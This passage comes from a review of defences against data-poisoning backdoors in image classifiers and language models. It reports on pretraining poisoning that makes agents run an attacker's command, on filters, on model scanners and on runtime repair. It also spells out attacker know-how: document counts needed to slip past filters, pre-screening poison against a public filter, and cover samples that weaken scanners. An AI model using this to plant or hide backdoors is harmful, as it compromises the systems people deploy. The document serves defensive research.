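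When 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned, the backdoor survived all the clean training. When the trigger was a type of file path that could occur naturally on the victim's computer, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts. The rate was 51.9% for the mid-sized model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the rate was only 10.5% even for the largest model.

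Allowing 32 attempts makes these rates look high. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, an attack that worked about 8% of the time would succeed at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of prompts. Hu and colleagues justify the measure by noting that a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

The study doesn't establish that 250 documents would be enough for a backdoor like this. A poisoning rate of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, about 240 times the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The largest model's attack success rate stayed above zero when the researchers cut the poison to 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens. That is close to Souly and colleagues' amount, but a success rate above zero is a much weaker result than a backdoor that works reliably, and the tests at lower poisoning rates used only one training run each.

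Vulnerability also depended on more than the number of poisoned documents. All three models were trained on the same amount of poison, but the largest was far more vulnerable, and changing the trigger made a ninefold difference.

### Getting 250 documents past a filter

Suppose an attack needs *k* documents in the training data and a filter misses a share *m* of the poison. The attacker then has to insert about *k*/*m* documents. If *k* is 250 and the filter catches 95%, that comes to

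250 / 0.05 = 5,000.

At the average document length in Souly and colleagues' tests, 5,000 documents would make up only about 0.003% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. If a second filter also caught 95% and its errors were independent of the first's, an attacker would need to insert 100,000 documents. If it missed exactly the same documents as the first, the attacker would still need only 5,000.

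This calculation assumes the filter catches each poisoned document with the same probability, so its result can be too high or too low. A filter that catches 95% of poison on average may catch none from a particular attack. PSBD, FLARE and AGPD caught almost none of the poison from BAAT. An attacker who knows which attack the filter misses needs only 250 documents. If the filter is public, the attacker can also run it in advance and submit only documents that pass.

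Inserting more poison may not help the attacker. If the poisoned documents are all similar, a filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. A defender who finds a few may also be able to trace the rest through whoever supplied them. Many detectors also find larger amounts of poison more easily. In Hayase and colleagues' one-pixel attack, spectral signatures left 147 poisoned images in the data when 250 had been inserted, but only 29 when 500 had been.

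The same effect matters when a defender runs detectors one after another. If the first detector removes most of the poison and the defender retrains the preliminary model on the remaining data, the second detector has to find a much rarer signal, and its published detection rate may no longer apply. Running both detectors on the original data and combining their flags avoids this problem, although any poison that both miss will remain.

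The poisoned documents that detectors miss may also be unusually weak or strong. Shan and colleagues found that the poison their method missed had contributed little to the attack. But their method detects samples that influenced the model, so it tends to miss the ones that didn't. A filter that flags strange text doesn't have this tendency, so the poison it misses may work as well as any other.

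### Scanning the trained model

If poison gets through the filters, the defender can still examine the trained model before using it. For each class, many scanners for image classifiers search for an input, or a small change to inputs, that pushes the model as strongly as possible towards that class. A planted trigger should make one class unusually easy to reach, so the scanner reports a backdoor if it finds such a class.

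Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, tested scanners on attacks that used as little poison as possible while still succeeding often. For each attack, they trained ten backdoored models and scanned each five times. A scan counted as correct only if it also named the target class. The scanner UNICORN detected 95% of BadNets models in its developers' tests, where 5% of the data was poisoned, but 54% in these tests, where 0.1% was poisoned (50 images on CIFAR-10).

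The table shows the detection rates for three versions of the attack at the same poisoning rate. In the last column, the attacker also added an equal number of cover samples:

| Scanner | Clean models wrongly flagged | Trigger works on all classes | Trigger works on one class | One class, with cover samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNICORN | 48% | 54% | 80% | 56% |
| BTI-DBF | 100% | 72% | 84% | 60% |
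| Neural Cleanse | 28% | 90% | 94% | 48% |
| MMBD | 14% | 82% | 66% | 40% |
| MMBD-CSO | 4% | 92% | 96% | 70% |

UNICORN's fall from 95% to 54% probably isn't due to the poisoning rate alone. At the same low poisoning rate, it detected 80% of the backdoored models when the trigger worked on only one class, and the 95% comes from a different paper with its own setup. UNICORN also flagged almost half of the clean models, so a warning from it would be weak evidence of a backdoor even if it caught every backdoored model.

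MMBD-CSO, the scanner that Yang, Miller and Kesidis propose, did much better. The original MMBD looks for an input *z* that gives class *t* the largest possible lead over every other class. Some clean classes have such distinctive features that they also achieve a large lead. MMBD-CSO therefore maximises

*g*ₜ(*z*) − maxₖ *g*ₖ(*z*) − *λC*ₜ(*z*),

where *g*ₜ is the model's score for class *t*, the maximum is over the other classes, and *C*ₜ measures how closely the representation of *z* resembles the features of clean images in class *t*. The last term discourages the search from using the class's natural features, so a large remaining lead is more likely to come from a trigger. The method needs ten clean images per class.

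MMBD-CSO detected only 20% of models with a WaNet backdoor that worked on one class, even with 5% of the data poisoned. Cover samples made every scanner in the table less reliable, just as they weaken detectors that examine the training data. So a defender can't assume a scanner will catch what the data filters miss.

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler test. Its scanner, HTell, feeds random numbers into the final part of the network, which turns representations into answers. For most types of network, it then averages the probability the network gives each class and reports a backdoor if the highest average exceeds a threshold. This works if planting the backdoor enlarged the region of representations that the network assigns to the target class.

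HTell detected 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of 426 clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per model. But the default poisoning rate was 10%. In a separate test with patch triggers, HTell detected all 48 backdoored models at 10%, 46 at 5% and 43 at 1%, the lowest rate tested. Yu and colleagues set its thresholds using 85 clean and 485 backdoored models they trained themselves, which takes far more work than the scan.

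MMBD detected 82% of BadNets models at 0.1% poison in the first team's test, but only 9 of 48 models (19%) at 1% poison in Yu and colleagues' test. The triggers, networks and thresholds differed, so neither detection rate is dependable for a new model.

Filtering may also leave so little poison that the scanner often misses the backdoor, but still enough for the attack to work. Suppose an attacker poisons 5% of CIFAR-10, or 2,500 images, and a filter catches 98% of them. The remaining 50 images are 0.1% of the dataset, and at that level UNICORN missed 46% of the backdoors in the test above. A defender relying on UNICORN's published 95% might have expected it to miss only one in 20.

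False alarms also limit scanning. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, about 32% of the models HTell flagged would have one. Each false alarm could mean throwing away a finished training run. Both studies searched for an unusual target class in an image classifier, so their rates are weak evidence about language models, where a backdoor may have no target class.

### Repairing answers at runtime

The last layer of defense acts while the model is in use. Some systems have to answer even when an input looks suspicious. For example, a self-driving car can't ignore a traffic sign just because it has a sticker on it. In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) try to recover the correct answer by removing the trigger's effect from the model's representation of the input.

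FIRE relies on another detector to flag suspicious inputs, then estimates the direction *b* in which the trigger moves representations. It does this partly by comparing the average flagged input with the average of 100 clean ones, and partly by checking how flagged inputs change when it blurs and recolours them. It then replaces the representation *x* with *x* − *b* and runs the rest of the network. FIRE tries this at several layers in turn and uses the first result that changes the model's answer. Its estimate of *b* improves as more flagged inputs arrive.

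The researchers tested seven attacks on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training data poisoned. They also tested what happens when some of the flagged inputs are actually clean:

| Flagged inputs that are clean | Correct answers on the first triggered input | Correct answers on the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.8% | 72.8% |
| 10% | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| 20% | 18.0% | 68.5% |

Without FIRE, the models answered about 2% of triggered inputs correctly, so the repair helps a lot. A moderate number of false positives does little harm on average, but the effect varied between attacks. With 20% clean inputs, accuracy on the tenth input fell by 12 points for WaNet and rose by 6 for Blend. Accuracy may have risen for Blend because clean inputs make the estimated *b* smaller, which could help if FIRE had been removing too much.

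These tests leave out triggered inputs that the upstream detector misses. FIRE doesn't process those, so the model usually gives the attacker's answer. If the detector caught 90% of triggered inputs and FIRE repaired 72.8% of them, the system would answer about 66% of all triggered inputs correctly. The defence would be even weaker against an attacker who needs only one success, because FIRE repairs barely a fifth of first attempts on CIFAR-10. Ahlers and colleagues also report accuracy only for triggered inputs, so the results don't show how often FIRE makes a correct answer wrong on a clean input.

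Much like spectral signatures, FIRE also depends on the trigger shifting representations in a consistent direction. An attack with several triggers might need several corrections, a case the researchers leave to later work. If such an attack gets past a data filter because its samples' representations don't shift in the same direction, it could get past FIRE for the same reason.

### What tests of whole stacks would need to measure

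None of the studies cited here measures how often an attack still works against several data detectors, a model scan and runtime repair combined. Tamang comes closest, testing spectral signatures and activation clustering on the same data. Both failed once poison made up half of the target class. Draganov and colleagues found that some model-written text got past all 11 data-level defences they tried, which also suggests that many defences can miss the same text.

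Measuring the overlap between data detectors wouldn't require new detectors or much extra computation. Yang and colleagues already ran nine on the same datasets, so a list of the images each one flagged would show how many poisoned images any combination missed. Testing whether those images still plant a backdoor would take one more training run for each combination and attack. A test of later layers of defense would then have to scan that retrained model, because a model trained on the unfiltered data would contain a stronger backdoor and make the scanner look better than it is.
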